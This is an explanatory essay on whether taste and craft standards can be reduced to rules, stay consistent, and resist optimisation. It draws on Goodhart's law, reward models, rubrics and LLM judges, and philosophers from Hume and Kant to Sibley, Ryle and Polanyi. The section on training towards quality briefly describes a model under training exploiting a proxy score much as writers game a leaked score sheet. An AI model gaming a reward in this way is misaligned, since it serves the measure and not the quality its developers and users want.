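# Taste and craft judgement as standards that resist optimisation

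## What does it mean to say that taste resists optimisation?

People who judge work for a living, such as editors, joiners, designers and mathematicians, often hold that nothing measurable can replace their standard of good work. Many add that this keeps the standard steady where people game scores. This view is old in criticism and the crafts. It became a public debate in 2025 and 2026, as companies trained AI systems to score well on measures of quality and some of those companies' leaders began to describe taste as a human advantage.

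A magazine editor reads two hundred submitted stories and picks the six she has room for. She can say something about each choice (one has an earned ending, another has no slack scenes), but she could not write down a test that would have picked the same six. She is using taste, the capacity to tell better work from worse by attending to the work itself, often without being able to state the criterion. If other editors apply her standard in their own work, it is also a craft standard, meaning a standard of good work shared by the practitioners of a skill. Graydon Carter, who edited Vanity Fair for many years, wrote in his memoir that all an editor has "is confidence in his or her own judgment and taste". Celine Nguyen quotes the line in her essay *Why We Like Things* (Asterisk, August 2026).

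Now the magazine grows, and its owner wants a process that junior readers can run. The editor looks back over the stories she has accepted and notices that most of them open mid-scene, stay under 4,000 words, go easy on adverbs and end on an image. The owner turns this into a score sheet out of 20. For a few months the sheet works rather well, because the writers have never heard of it and the stories that score 17 are mostly ones she would have taken anyway. The sheet is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the quality they really want. Then the criteria leak. Writers strip out adverbs and tack an image onto the last line. They have begun to optimise, which means to search for, or train towards, whatever scores highest on a stated objective. Soon the average submission scores 17, and the editor, reading the pile one evening, wants none of it. (This is Goodhart's law,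 the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise it.)

The obvious advice, to throw away the sheet and go back to judging by eye, rests on more than one belief about her eye.

### Three claims

Irreducibility is the claim that no measurable objective is equivalent to a standard of taste, so no score sheet, however long, would do the editor's job. Consistency is the claim that judgements of taste stay the same across occasions, judges and attempts to sway them. This would mean that she would pick the same six stories next month, a colleague would pick roughly the same six, and a flattering cover letter would change nothing. Resistance is the claim that a standard of taste still picks out good work when someone optimises to satisfy it, so she would still end up with six good stories if two hundred writers studied her and wrote to please her.

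People who argue about irreducibility often have different strengths of it in mind:

- The standard is not definable by rules. No procedure that a clerk or a simple program could follow would return the editor's verdicts.
- The standard is not fully statable in words. She could write a long essay about what she wants, with all the loose terms she likes, and it would still leave out something she relies on. Philosophers call such knowledge tacit.
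- The standard is not learnable from examples. A person or machine with access to every verdict she ever gave could not come to judge new stories as she does.

The board game Go shows that a machine can learn an expert judgement that nobody has managed to turn into rules. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, described the history in a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published. Programmers had built strong chess machines by combining handwritten heuristics with brute-force search. That approach never worked for Go, where every piece has the same value and even the top players rely on pattern and intuition. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned its judgement instead, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol. But the rules of Go determine the winner without a master's opinion. Short stories have no such score, so AlphaGo's success does not show that a machine could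 learn the editor's taste.

Suppose a machine did learn her standard. Its score would then be a measurable objective equivalent to that standard, even if no one could extract a rule from the machine. A defender could still truthfully say that her taste can't be defined by rules or fully put into words. I suspect few defenders would find much comfort in that, since they wanted irreducibility to mean that nothing could substitute for her.

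People can aim at a standard even if nobody can write it down, and a standard can change even if nobody can aim at it, so each of the three claims needs its own argument.

In *LLMs don't have Taste Buds*, Ahmad Moussa (2026), who makes and writes about digital art, describes a standard that is both hard to state and unsteady. He keeps or drops an idea according to the joy it brings him, a sense he can hardly explain even to himself. He also concedes that working by feel "does not necessarily foster the most consistent of practices".

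Gordon Lish, the fiction editor who cut most of Raymond Carver's stories to half their intended length, had the opposite character. By Nguyen's account, he imposed a uniform style on the writers around him, and the critic Sven Birkerts complained that nearly all of them produced slight, fragmented work. This may show a strong teacher forming a school, or writers learning what one powerful reader would accept. On the second reading, Lish's consistency made him easier to satisfy. His writers didn't need a score sheet, because an attentive writer can learn a good deal about where to aim from a run of acceptances and rejections. Taste that can't be reduced to a score sheet may therefore still be open to optimisation.

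Nor does resistance need irreducibility. A formal proof in mathematics counts as valid if every step follows from the axioms by listed rules, and a program can check it. Anyone may read the rules, and reading them is little help to a cheat, because the way to satisfy them is to prove the theorem. (Whether the theorem was worth proving is another matter, and there mathematicians do talk about taste.)

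The claims are not fully independent, because resistance requires some consistency. An editor who drew her six stories by lottery would be impossible to game, but she would not have resistance, which requires that she still pick out good work. Beyond that, each claim needs its own evidence. A study in which judges contradict themselves is evidence against consistency but has no bearing on irreducibility. A program that predicts an editor's choices is evidence against irreducibility, but it does not show what would happen once writers began writing for the program.

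### How developers train AI systems towards quality

Machine learning uses measures much like the owner's score sheet. A large language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent but doesn't make it particularly favour good answers over bad ones. Developers therefore train it further, and for that they need some signal of quality.

One source is preference data. People look at two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a second model that learns from these choices to give any output a score. In the usual recipe each work x gets a single number r(x), and the chance that a person prefers A to B is

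P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred; a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the choices people made. The language model then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In the conversation McDowell published, Hassabis described the testers' yes and no as a "very low bandwidth" channel that nonetheless changes what the model understands.

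The formula places every work on one scale, so when developers pool the choices of two editors with opposite preferences, a story that one loves and the other hates scores in the middle. Govindan Rangarajan, the director of the Indian Institute of Science, made a similar complaint about scientific taste in a public conversation with Hassabis, transcribed in IISc's *Fireside Chat*. He said that training on human feedback "tends to average things out" and that little of interest comes from the average. He suggested apprenticing a model to a single master scientist who would correct it constantly, so that later systems might trace their lineage to particular people. He had no experiment to support the suggestion, but it implies that the problem is whose preferences developers collect. On that view, taste might be perfectly learnable from the right examples.

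Developers also use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for scoring a work item by item. The magazine's sheet was one. Increasingly, the scorer is an LLM judge, a large language model that developers ask to grade or compare works. An LLM judge can fill in a rubric or give a holistic judgement, a verdict on the whole work that is not computed from item scores. When a property is mechanical enough, developers can use a verifier, a program that checks it directly, for instance by running code against its tests.

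Each tool depends on an assumption about irreducibility. A verifier works only if rules can define the property being checked. A rubric works only if words can carry most of what matters. For a reward model, it is enough that a machine can learn the standard from examples. Even when the assumption holds, a developer can still run into resistance, because once training begins, the model is in the same position as the writers after the leak and can make far more attempts than they could.

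### The debate of 2025 and 2026

Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, posted in February 2026 that "taste is a new core skill." *Have good taste?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) collects similar remarks from around that time. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, predicted that taste would matter more when anyone can make anything, because what people choose to make would then set them apart. Dane Knecht, the chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, agreed that building had become easy and knowing what to build was the hard part. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, listed taste among the things that make a good research team. By March the word had become as much a cliché in technology as "disruption" once was, according to the magazine column that opens RealClearBooks' *Why Tech Bros Are Now Obsessed with Taste* (2026).

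Most of this is a claim about prices. When making things gets cheap, choosing well among them becomes worth more. That would be true even if taste were learnable, erratic and easy to fool, as long as people chose better than machines. Brockman's post doesn't commit him to any of the three claims.

Hassabis went further in the IISc conversation on 17 February 2026, calling taste probably the hardest thing in science for machines to mimic. He said people pick up part of it from their teachers but develop it properly only by doing research, and that a machine would likely need to run its own experiments in the same way. Whether one could learn it "remains to be seen". He was firmer about the arts at the Cannes Lions advertising festival in June. Marketing Edge's *Cannes Lions 2026* (2026) quotes him as saying that a work's craft and soul must come from people "at least for the foreseeable future".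 These remarks are a hedged, time-limited version of the strongest irreducibility claim, that taste can't be learned from examples. He was not discussing what happens to a standard under optimisation.

Nguyen links the current interest in taste to generative AI, which moves office work from producing things towards selecting among them. People were also thinking about jobs. In the week of Altman's remark, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, the payments company Block announced that it was laying off 4,000 of its more than 10,000 staff, partly because of AI. There is a precedent from 1835, when British factories outproduced everyone else's but French goods still won the luxury trade. The politician William Ewart asked Parliament how the country might improve its taste, and publicly funded design schools and museums such as the V&A followed. The Victorians disagreed about how to teach taste but assumed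 that people could learn it.

Nguyen's main complaint is that people who invoke taste today often fail to explain what it is. She also finds it odd that many people in Silicon Valley expect AI to write novels and prove theorems, which takes taste as well as technique, yet are sure that taste will stay human. These beliefs are hard to reconcile, because a system that reliably wrote good novels would need some way to reject bad sentences.

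Her own account is less mystical. She trained her eye as a designer by looking through thousands of posters, magazines and websites, then taking criticism from colleagues, and she admits that this sounds much like how developers train a model. She thinks people differ in being selective. Anthropic's settlement with a group of authors implies that its models were trained on at least 482,460 books, yet she prefers the stories of Lydia Davis, who has surely read fewer, to anything by Claude Opus 4.8. This is a fair point about one model's writing but a weaker argument about taste, since plenty of good editors write mediocre fiction, and a learner that learns differently and less efficiently may still reach the same judgements.

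Nguyen doesn't rely on consistency either. She writes that good taste is always shifting and that tastes everybody shares are boring. Jane Austin reports in *will the ad industry pass the taste test?* that a panel of advertising executives came to a similar view in June 2026. One of them, Chaka Sobhani, recalled that people had laughed at the Impressionists and had been wrong. The example shows that the verdicts of one period are unreliable, but it also assumes that judgements of taste can be right or wrong.

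### The sceptic's suspicion

Nguyen writes that taste has become "the catch-all term for what's left". A sceptic might suspect that the word just means whatever machines cannot yet do. The literary scholar Leif Weatherby told her that language models already contain judgements of taste, from sources such as the criticism in their training text and the ratings people give their answers. He said that talk of taste as a last human preserve reflects anxiety among executives whose own products are deskilling their industry. Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, was blunter: "If an AI can train on it, it can learn it." After using OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3 Codex, he wrote that he felt in it something like taste, which people had always said AI would never have. *AI and taste* (2026) discusses what he wrote.

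One user's feeling about a model is weak evidence that the model has taste, but the pattern he describes is familiar. AlphaGo found strategies that no professional had played. Infobae's *Demis Hassabis, CEO de Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Hassabis now asks whether a machine could invent a game as beautiful as Go. Hassabis can fairly answer that these were always different levels of creativity, though someone who remembers AlphaGo in 2016 may still feel that the standard for creativity has been raised.

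If the sceptic is right that people stop calling a judgement taste once a machine masters it, then taste is irreducible only by definition, which is uninteresting. But this misuse of the word would not show that it refers to nothing real. Ewart used it to compare French manufacturers with British ones. Moussa recalls Steve Jobs saying in a 1996 documentary that Microsoft had no taste, which was also a comparison between groups of people. Neither man was contrasting people with machines. And if taste is the capacity to tell better work from worse by attending to the work, nothing in that definition prevents a machine from having it.

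The remedy is to fix the test before seeing the result. The editor could seal her six choices in an envelope before a model chooses from the same two hundred stories. If, over many such piles, the model agreed with her as often as she agrees with herself, she would have to give up the claim that nobody could learn her taste from examples, and she could not reply that choosing stories had never been a matter of taste.

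## Are judgements of taste governed by rules?

The sealed envelope would test whether anyone could learn the editor's taste from her choices. Philosophers have mostly asked instead whether anyone could write that taste down as rules. Much of the argument depends on what a critic is doing when she gives reasons.

### Hume's true judges

David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), began with two common-sense views that conflict. People say there is no disputing about taste, because a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself and so can't be mistaken. Yet nobody takes seriously a reader who thinks John Ogilby's verse is as good as Milton's. Hume concluded that some people have better taste than others, and he looked for a standard for identifying them.

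He did believe in rules of art. For him they were generalisations about "what has been universally found to please in all countries and in all ages". The rules answer to the pleasure, so critics must give up a rule if the supposed fault turns out to please. (The poet Ariosto mixes serious and comic styles and keeps interrupting his own story. Hume thought readers enjoyed him in spite of this, but he granted that if they enjoyed him because of it, it couldn't be a fault.)

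Experts matter because small qualities are hard to detect in a mixture. Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* in which two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a cask. Both call it good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People ridicule them both until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume compares a general rule of composition to that key. The key let the kinsmen prove how fine their palates were to people who couldn't taste the difference, but their palates would have been just as fine if no one had found it.

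The comparison is incomplete because the key proves only that the wine had touched iron and leather, not that a trace of iron makes wine worse. An editor can likewise prove to a doubter that a story's last three pages repeat what he already knows, but he can still reply that he likes them. Hume would have the editor find a principle the doubter already accepts, illustrate it with works he enjoys, and show that it applies to the story. This only works on someone whose responses already fit the principle.

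Hume's standard of taste is the joint verdict of true judges. A true judge has good sense, a perception delicate enough to notice every ingredient of a work, practice in the art, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. Critics object that this is circular, since good works are the ones good judges approve and we recognise good judges by the works they approve. Hume himself called the difficulty "embarrassing", but answered that whether someone has these qualities is a question of fact, which people can investigate like any other.

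That answer works for some of the qualities. Anyone can find out how many novels a critic has read, and hiding authors' names removes some kinds of prejudice. The answer works less well for delicacy, which Hume would test against models that many nations and ages have admired. This widens the circle to include two thousand years of Homer's readers, but it gives little help with a new story. Hume's other example of an absurd ranking, which put John Bunyan level with Joseph Addison, is a warning against his confidence, since few critics would find it absurd now.

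Hume gives little support to the view that taste is both irreducible to rules and constant. He thought taste had general principles, and he allowed that a reader might blamelessly prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty.

### Kant's two senses of "concept"

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), noticed that people who say "everyone has his own taste" still quarrel about taste. He distinguished quarrelling from disputing, in which each side hopes to win by proof from definite concepts. People who quarrel have no such proof, but each side thinks the other ought to agree.

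Kant drew a contradiction from this, which he called the antinomy of taste. A judgement of taste can't rest on concepts, because then we could settle it by proof. But it must rest on concepts, because otherwise we would have no right to expect others to agree. Kant resolved this by distinguishing two senses of "concept". A determinate concept, such as that of a triangle, specifies features that we can check an object for. A judgement of taste rests on an indeterminate concept, the idea of something that underlies both the object and the people judging it, which nobody can perceive or know more about. This idea is supposed to justify the demand for agreement without providing a premise for a proof.

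A reader can doubt that this mysterious something exists and still accept the observation that led Kant to it. Kant also denied that collecting votes could justify the demand. If 80% of readers in a poll like a story, neither that result nor a perfect forecast of it gives the other 20% a reason to think they have missed something. Preference data are votes, so this limits what developers can conclude from them, but not how well a model can predict them.

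Kant declared a definite objective principle of taste "absolutely impossible", because a judgement derived from one would not be a judgement of taste. This is a claim about how someone reaches a verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* distinguishes determining judgement, which places a particular thing under a concept the judge already has, from reflecting judgement, which has no such concept to apply. Using the magazine's score sheet requires determining judgement. A clerk with a far better sheet might match all of the editor's verdicts, and Kant's argument would show only that the clerk wasn't using taste.

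### Sibley's argument, step by step

The British philosopher Frank Sibley made the no-rules claim precise enough to test against cases. In *Aesthetic Concepts* (Sibley, 1959), he considered descriptions such as "delicate", "balanced", "trite" and "tightly-knit". He called a term aesthetic if applying it takes taste, by which he meant an ability to notice things rather than a personal liking. Non-aesthetic features are those that anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can find, such as pale colours or a reconciliation in the fifth act.

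1. Aesthetic qualities depend on non-aesthetic features. A picture may be delicate because of its pastel shades and curving lines. If nobody can say what makes another picture unbalanced, it is still fair to look for an answer.
2. No set of features defines an aesthetic term in the way that four equal sides and four right angles define a square. Things are graceful in endlessly different ways.
3. The features don't add up to a sufficient case either, as they do for "intelligent". Being good at chess can only count towards intelligence, and with enough abilities of that kind on the list nobody can deny that a person is intelligent. But "pale pink, somewhat curving, lightly mottled" never obliges us to call a vase delicate, however long the description gets. The vase may be insipid, since delicate and insipid things have nearly the same typical features.
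4. Adding "unless" doesn't help. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had described concepts that apply unless something defeats them, so that offer and acceptance make a contract unless there was fraud, duress or lunacy. Someone could assure us that a vase has all the typical features of grace and nothing that usually spoils it, and we would still have to look.
5. A finer vocabulary doesn't help. Even if we could name or sample every exact shade, the colour that makes one picture delicate might ruin another.

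Sibley concluded that a non-aesthetic description can never establish that an aesthetic term applies, though it can sometimes establish that one doesn't. For example, a painting consisting only of very pale blue and grey bars on a fawn background can't be garish. If stories work the same way, the owner could safely use the sheet to reject some submissions, but never to confirm that one is good.

The argument rests on examples and on how people talk, so how widely it applies depends on how typical the examples are. Sibley admitted exceptions but regarded them as marginal. Among glasses of one kind, the thinner is often the more delicate, and a sufficiently grim description of a face may establish that it is hideous. In his best example, a failed picture in the manner of Degas may share more non-aesthetic features with a successful one than either shares with a successful Fragonard, so a judge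 who went by obvious resemblance would accept the failed picture.

Sibley's conclusion is also narrower than people sometimes take it to be. *Aesthetic and Non-Aesthetic* (Sibley, 2001), a later paper reprinted in his collected essays, distinguishes judgements that a work is graceful or balanced from verdicts, which are purely evaluative. The editor's choice of six stories is a verdict. Even if no rule lets us infer from sentence lengths that a story is "tightly-knit", some rule might still let us infer from that quality and a few others that it is "good".

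### What a critic's reasons do

Critics spend a lot of time pointing out a work's features, even though those features don't prove that it is graceful. The American philosopher Arnold Isenberg explained why in "Critical Communication" (1949). A critic who praises the wave-like outline of the figures in an El Greco is getting the viewer to look along that line, and what he sees fills in what her words left out. She isn't relying on a rule that wave-like outlines improve paintings. Isenberg even held that no purely descriptive statement about a work could commit us in advance to liking it better. Sibley thought this "highly questionable", but he agreed that the critic's job is to get people to see.

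Sibley listed the ways critics help us see a work's aesthetic qualities. They point out a detail, such as the tiny Icarus in Bruegel's painting, or name the quality they want us to notice. They use metaphors, ask us to imagine how flat the picture would look if a yellow were lighter, repeat themselves, and gesture. Sibley thought this was not mysterious, because adults use the same methods to teach children. Children skip and march to music before they can call it solemn or gay.

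Words can convey much of a standard of taste if listeners have the work in front of them and some ability to respond to it. A rubric item such as "has an earned ending" isn't a rule in Sibley's sense, because scoring it takes taste. He allowed that one aesthetic description might occasionally be enough to justify another, as when Johnson's dictionary defined "handsome" as "beautiful with dignity". A rubric full of aesthetic terms might convey an editor's standard quite well to another good reader, but be useless to someone without taste.

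Mary Mothersill defended a related view of beauty in *Beauty Restored* (1984). She denied that there are laws of taste, meaning true generalisations of the form "any work with this property is to that extent beautiful", but held that some judgements of taste are true. On her account, what makes a thing beautiful is so specific that only an indistinguishable object could share it, so a law stating it would cover only that thing and its perfect copies. On her view, it doesn't follow from "there are no rules" that "it's all subjective", an inference both sides of the present debate like to make.

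*Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* (2009) starts from Sibley but reaches a much more sceptical conclusion. It argues that we have no rational basis even for comparing two very similar works, because their aesthetic qualities are incommensurable. If so, the single number that a reward model assigns to each work might predict people's choices without measuring anything they were comparing. But the conclusion is hard to reconcile with ordinary revision. A writer who cuts a slack paragraph usually has two nearly identical drafts, and she can often tell which is better.

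### Objections to the no-rules view

Monroe Beardsley, the leading American defender of general reasons in criticism, argued that unity, complexity and intensity always count in a work's favour. Other features count for or against it depending on how they affect these three. On this view, general rules still hold when a touch of comedy improves one tragedy and harms another, because it makes the first more intense and the second less unified. Philosophers call those who agree with Beardsley generalists and their opponents particularists, and *Rethinking Critical Communication* (2010) traces the dispute through Isenberg's essay.

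Beardsley and Sibley disagree less than they seem to. Sibley's own list of aesthetic terms includes "unified", so Beardsley's criteria concern the step from aesthetic qualities to verdicts, while Sibley's main argument concerns the earlier step from non-aesthetic features to those qualities. Both could be right, in which case a critic could state her principles in full and someone without taste still couldn't apply them.

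In *Speaking of Art* (1973), Peter Kivy challenged Sibley's central claim by arguing that at least some aesthetic terms do have conditions. His main example was "unified", since a musician can point to features of a score, such as a single theme used throughout, that make a piece unified. A defender of Sibley can reply that a piece with one theme may still ramble, but this is less convincing for "unified" than it would be for "graceful". Kivy therefore probably shows that Sibley's claim holds much better for some of his terms than for others.

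In the same year, Ted Cohen doubted that the two kinds of term can be separated at all. Many supposedly aesthetic words can sometimes be applied without special sensitivity. Almost anyone, for example, can pick a graceful curve out of a row of jagged scrawls. If applying "graceful" only sometimes requires taste, then the need for taste can't sort the vocabulary into two groups. Sibley had partly anticipated this by describing a border area where people make easy remarks about gay or warm colours. But he also wrote that if someone merely followed a rule, "we should not say he was exercising taste". Together with his claim that taste concepts have no rules, this lets a sceptic object that people simply stop using the word "taste" whenever a rule succeeds.

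The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu raised a different objection. In *Distinction* (1979), he drew on surveys of French households and found that people's preferences in music, pictures and food followed their education and class. He concluded that what passes for a good eye is largely a way for privileged people to recognise one another. He made a similar argument about language. In Hua and Raley's summary (*Optimization Is Not All You Need*, 2026), the standard language is the one that dominant groups speak, and schools enforce it until everybody mistakes it for natural correctness.

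Bourdieu's criticism of taste as a marker of class applies easily to Hume, who wrote that the coarsest daub would fill "a peasant or Indian" with admiration, because such a person had seen nothing better. But the remark also contains a possible reply to Bourdieu. If taste comes from practice and comparison, and only some people have the time and money for them, then taste will track class even where it detects something real. The correlation alone can't establish whether taste is an unfairly distributed skill or a badge of rank. It would help to know whether people of other backgrounds come to the same judgements after equal exposure, and whether trained judges agree when they don't know whose work they are looking at. Either way, taste is learned on Bourdieu's account, since upper-class children learn theirs from examples at home.

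### Dependence without rules

Sibley's first step says that aesthetic qualities depend on plain features, and his conclusion is that no rule leads from one to the other. These fit together, and a little notation shows how. Let N(w) be a complete non-aesthetic description of a work w, down to the last comma or fleck of paint, and let D(w) say whether it is delicate. On a strict reading of dependence, and holding the setting and audience fixed,

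if N(v) = N(w), then D(v) = D(w).

That makes delicacy some function of the plain features, D = f(N), whether or not anyone can write f down.

Sibley rules out defining a quality such as delicacy by conditions that a person could understand and apply instead of looking. He can't be ruling out sufficient conditions of every kind. A digital picture with a million pixels and 24 bits for each can take only 2^24,000,000 forms, so a list of all the delicate ones would be a perfect condition for delicacy. The list would be useless, though, because whoever compiled it would have to look at each picture and use taste.

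Without needing a definition, a learner can take pairs of works and verdicts and adjust its own function until its outputs match the verdicts. Nothing in Sibley's argument prevents that function from coming close to f. He insisted that with aesthetic terms "we learn from samples and examples, not rules", so anyone who uses his argument to show that taste can't be learned from examples has to explain how people learn it that way.

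He did imagine one imitator, a man without sensitivity who is anxious to hide it. The man collects generalisations about what people call delicate, makes shrewd guesses, and often says the right thing. But a slight change in an object could ruin his calculations, and we could falsely tell him that something was delicate, and "explain" why, without his noticing. The owner's score sheet works much as this man does. The example is a weaker objection to a system that learns from the works themselves, because the man relies on generalisations he can formulate and, in the deception, on what people tell him.

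Still, something logically possible may be very hard in practice. Suppose that a work had just 20 features, each present or absent. There would be 1,048,576 possible works and 2^1,048,576 possible standards for sorting them into good and bad. After a learner had seen verdicts on 10,000 different works, 2^1,038,576 of these standards would still fit those verdicts but differ on the remaining works. A learner therefore has to favour some standards from the start, usually by assuming that similar works deserve similar verdicts. The failed Degas shows how this assumption can mislead a learner who measures similarity by the wrong features.

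Shared responses help people make these judgements. Sibley stressed that aesthetic education starts with what already catches a child's attention, such as roses, sunsets and great size, and could not succeed without it. A machine that lacked those responses might group works differently, agreeing with the editor about every familiar kind of story but disagreeing about an unfamiliar one. This gives defenders of irreducibility a respectable argument, but it rests on a prediction about where models trained to judge will fail, which only experiments on actual models can confirm.

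### Invention or malfunction

Minh Hua, who works at the data company Scale AI, and Rita Raley, a professor of English at the University of California, Santa Barbara, make a stronger claim about strange cases. They argue that an optimisation procedure can measure how improbable a text is but can't determine whether the improbability is an error or an invention, because only interpretation can settle that. Their favourite example is a 2019 story in which OpenAI's early model GPT-2 described a herd of four-horned unicorns in the Andes. The same tendency to fabricate also produces fake legal citations.

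They are right that improbability can't distinguish a good word from a mistake. The usual measure of improbability is surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the next word. A word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits whether it is a typing error or the best word in the poem. But this shows only that surprisal fails as a measure of quality. Reward models don't score surprisal, and they learn from the choices of people who have already done some interpreting.

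Hua and Raley reply that alignment, the training that steers a model towards approved behaviour, can't distinguish the unicorn from the fake citation. This claim looks too strong even on their own description, in which a reward model scores an answer together with the request. Such a model can learn to penalise an invented source in a legal brief and reward an invented animal in a story. They also report that when they gave GPT-2's original prompt to Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it replied that unicorns are mythological and did not continue the story. The reply is dull, but it shows one model's default behaviour, and a request for fiction might have changed it.

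Hua and Raley argue that a judge trained on precedent can only rate a deviation against what it knows, so it can't recognise "the deviation that revalues precedent". But people train on precedent too. The critics who laughed at the Impressionists had excellent training, and other people with much the same training came to admire them. Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment*, point out that the way we interpret art in museums isn't innate but was developed over time by art historians and critics. If people learned how to interpret art, then the need for interpretation doesn't by itself put invention beyond a learner. Hua and Raley would need evidence that machines are worse at this than people. One could test this by training a judge only on criticism written before some change of taste, then showing it the works that critics later came to admire.

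They are more persuasive about whether people can appeal against a standard. Academies and schoolmasters enforced narrow standards, but people could argue with them, and many appeals in literary history succeeded. Nobody can argue with a fixed reward model during a training run, so Sibley's critic, who points and repeats herself until somebody sees, would have no one to talk to. Developers can retrain the model later, and a critic can put her case to an LLM judge in words, though if the judge changes its verdict, it may be responding to her reasons or only to her insistence.

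The essay opens with a garbled line from one of the roughly two million GPT-2 samples that OpenAI released in 2019. It closes by observing that what people then classified as noise now serves as an epigraph, though "nothing in the tokens has changed." This creates a difficulty for the essay. If the line was worth returning to because of something in it, its value depends on features that a learner might pick up. If its value came entirely from the two scholars who chose it, they didn't find that value by attending to the work, and any other line might have done as well.

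## Can craft standards be passed on without being written down?

Sibley thought that people learn words such as "graceful" from examples instead of rules, and people learn the standards of most crafts in much the same way. A joiner's apprentice works for years beside someone who already makes good joints and learns to recognise a good one, though neither of them ever writes down what makes it good. This may be because nobody could, or because nobody has taken the trouble.

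### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. Someone can know every fact in an angling manual and still fish badly, and a witty person may be unable to give a single rule for making jokes. Ryle was arguing against the idea that acting intelligently always means first consulting a truth and then applying it.

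His argument is a regress. Suppose an editor cuts a paragraph intelligently only if she first considers some principle about cutting. But she can also consider principles well or badly, since she might choose one that doesn't fit the case. To choose well, she would first have to consider a second principle about choosing principles, then a third, and so on, and she would never cut anything. So people must do some things intelligently before they state any principles.

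Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave this kind of knowledge the name "tacit" and summed it up in the remark that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Personal Knowledge* (1958) he worked out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright. If the bicycle leans at an angle θ while travelling at speed v, the rider must steer along a curve of radius

r = v² / (g tan θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres a second and a lean of 5° the radius is about 29 metres, and at half the speed it is about 7. Hardly any cyclist knows this, and learning it wouldn't help a beginner, who has no time to do the sum before falling off.

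Polanyi treated connoisseurship as a skill, like cycling. A wine taster, or a doctor who recognises a disease at the bedside, learned what to notice by practising beside someone who already could. On his account, an apprentice who watches and copies a master picks up rules that the master doesn't know he follows. The apprentice has to accept the master's authority for a while, because a beginner can't yet see why the master's way is better. A craft passed on this way can be lost within a generation if nobody practises it.

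Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, in "Knowing How" (2001), replied that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. Knowing where the station is means knowing that it is in a particular place. Likewise, they argued, knowing how to ride a bicycle means knowing that a particular way of riding is a way for you to ride. They answered the regress argument by denying that people must contemplate a fact before using it. Someone who knows that turning the knob opens the door can turn it without first thinking about that fact.

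A spectator who doesn't know how to ride could point at a cyclist and know that *that* is a way to ride. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that the rider must think of the way of riding in a practical manner. Critics suspect that this requirement reintroduces Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that under another name.

If Stanley and Williamson are right, a master's skill is a kind of factual knowledge, which removes one argument that it can't be put into words. But it may still be impossible to write down, because the master may be able to express the relevant fact only by saying "like this" and demonstrating.

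### A laser and a crystal

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) examines what happens when people try to copy a skill from written sources. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins traced how a new gas laser spread to Britain from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it. The hard part of building the laser was spreading an electrical discharge evenly through gas at atmospheric pressure before it collapsed into an arc. By the summer of 1971, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed people at all seven and at five North American laboratories involved in the transfer. He could easily tell who had succeeded, because a laser either works or doesn't.

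Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports to go on. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on someone from it. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy, couldn't get it to work, and gave up.

Some of this was ordinary secrecy. A scientist told Collins that he had always told visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But visits where nothing was held back failed too, because the builders didn't know which parts mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the curved surface of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously found the electrodes impossible to make. Two others made electrodes that worked, one by filing them roughly to shape from templates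 and the other, in America, by using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

The early articles were mostly claims to have been first, so their failure as manuals is weak evidence about what a careful manual could do. A later article gave scale drawings and part numbers. An American laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call switched the electrodes from aluminium to graphite.

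Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, describes a longer struggle to match a measurement. Physicists wanted mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors made of a material that rings for a long time when struck. They measure this by a quality factor, Q = πfτ, where f is the frequency and τ is the time the vibration takes to fall to about 37% of its starting size. At 40,000 vibrations a second, a crystal with a Q of 10⁸ takes about 13 minutes to fade that far. For some twenty years a group at Moscow State University had claimed values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire. Until 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured above about 5 × 10⁷, and some Western physicists had begun to doubt the Russian claims.

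In the summer of 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian whom Collins calls Checkhov spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the team tried twenty different suspensions over three weeks without getting a Q above 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that the crystal wasn't as good as he had said. He came back in June 1999 with another, and after a week's work they measured a Q above 10⁸. An American-grown crystal gave a similar result, so the high Q didn't depend on Russian sapphire. By September a member of the Glasgow team had repeated the measurement at Stanford without any Russian present.

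The skill lay in hanging the crystal from a loop of thread that drained almost no energy from it. Glasgow had used steel piano wire and a long suspension. Checkhov used fine Chinese silk and a very short one, and repeatedly adjusted the clamp by tiny amounts. He greased the thread with lard, or by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. He also kept going for days after the Glasgow team would have accepted a reading as final.

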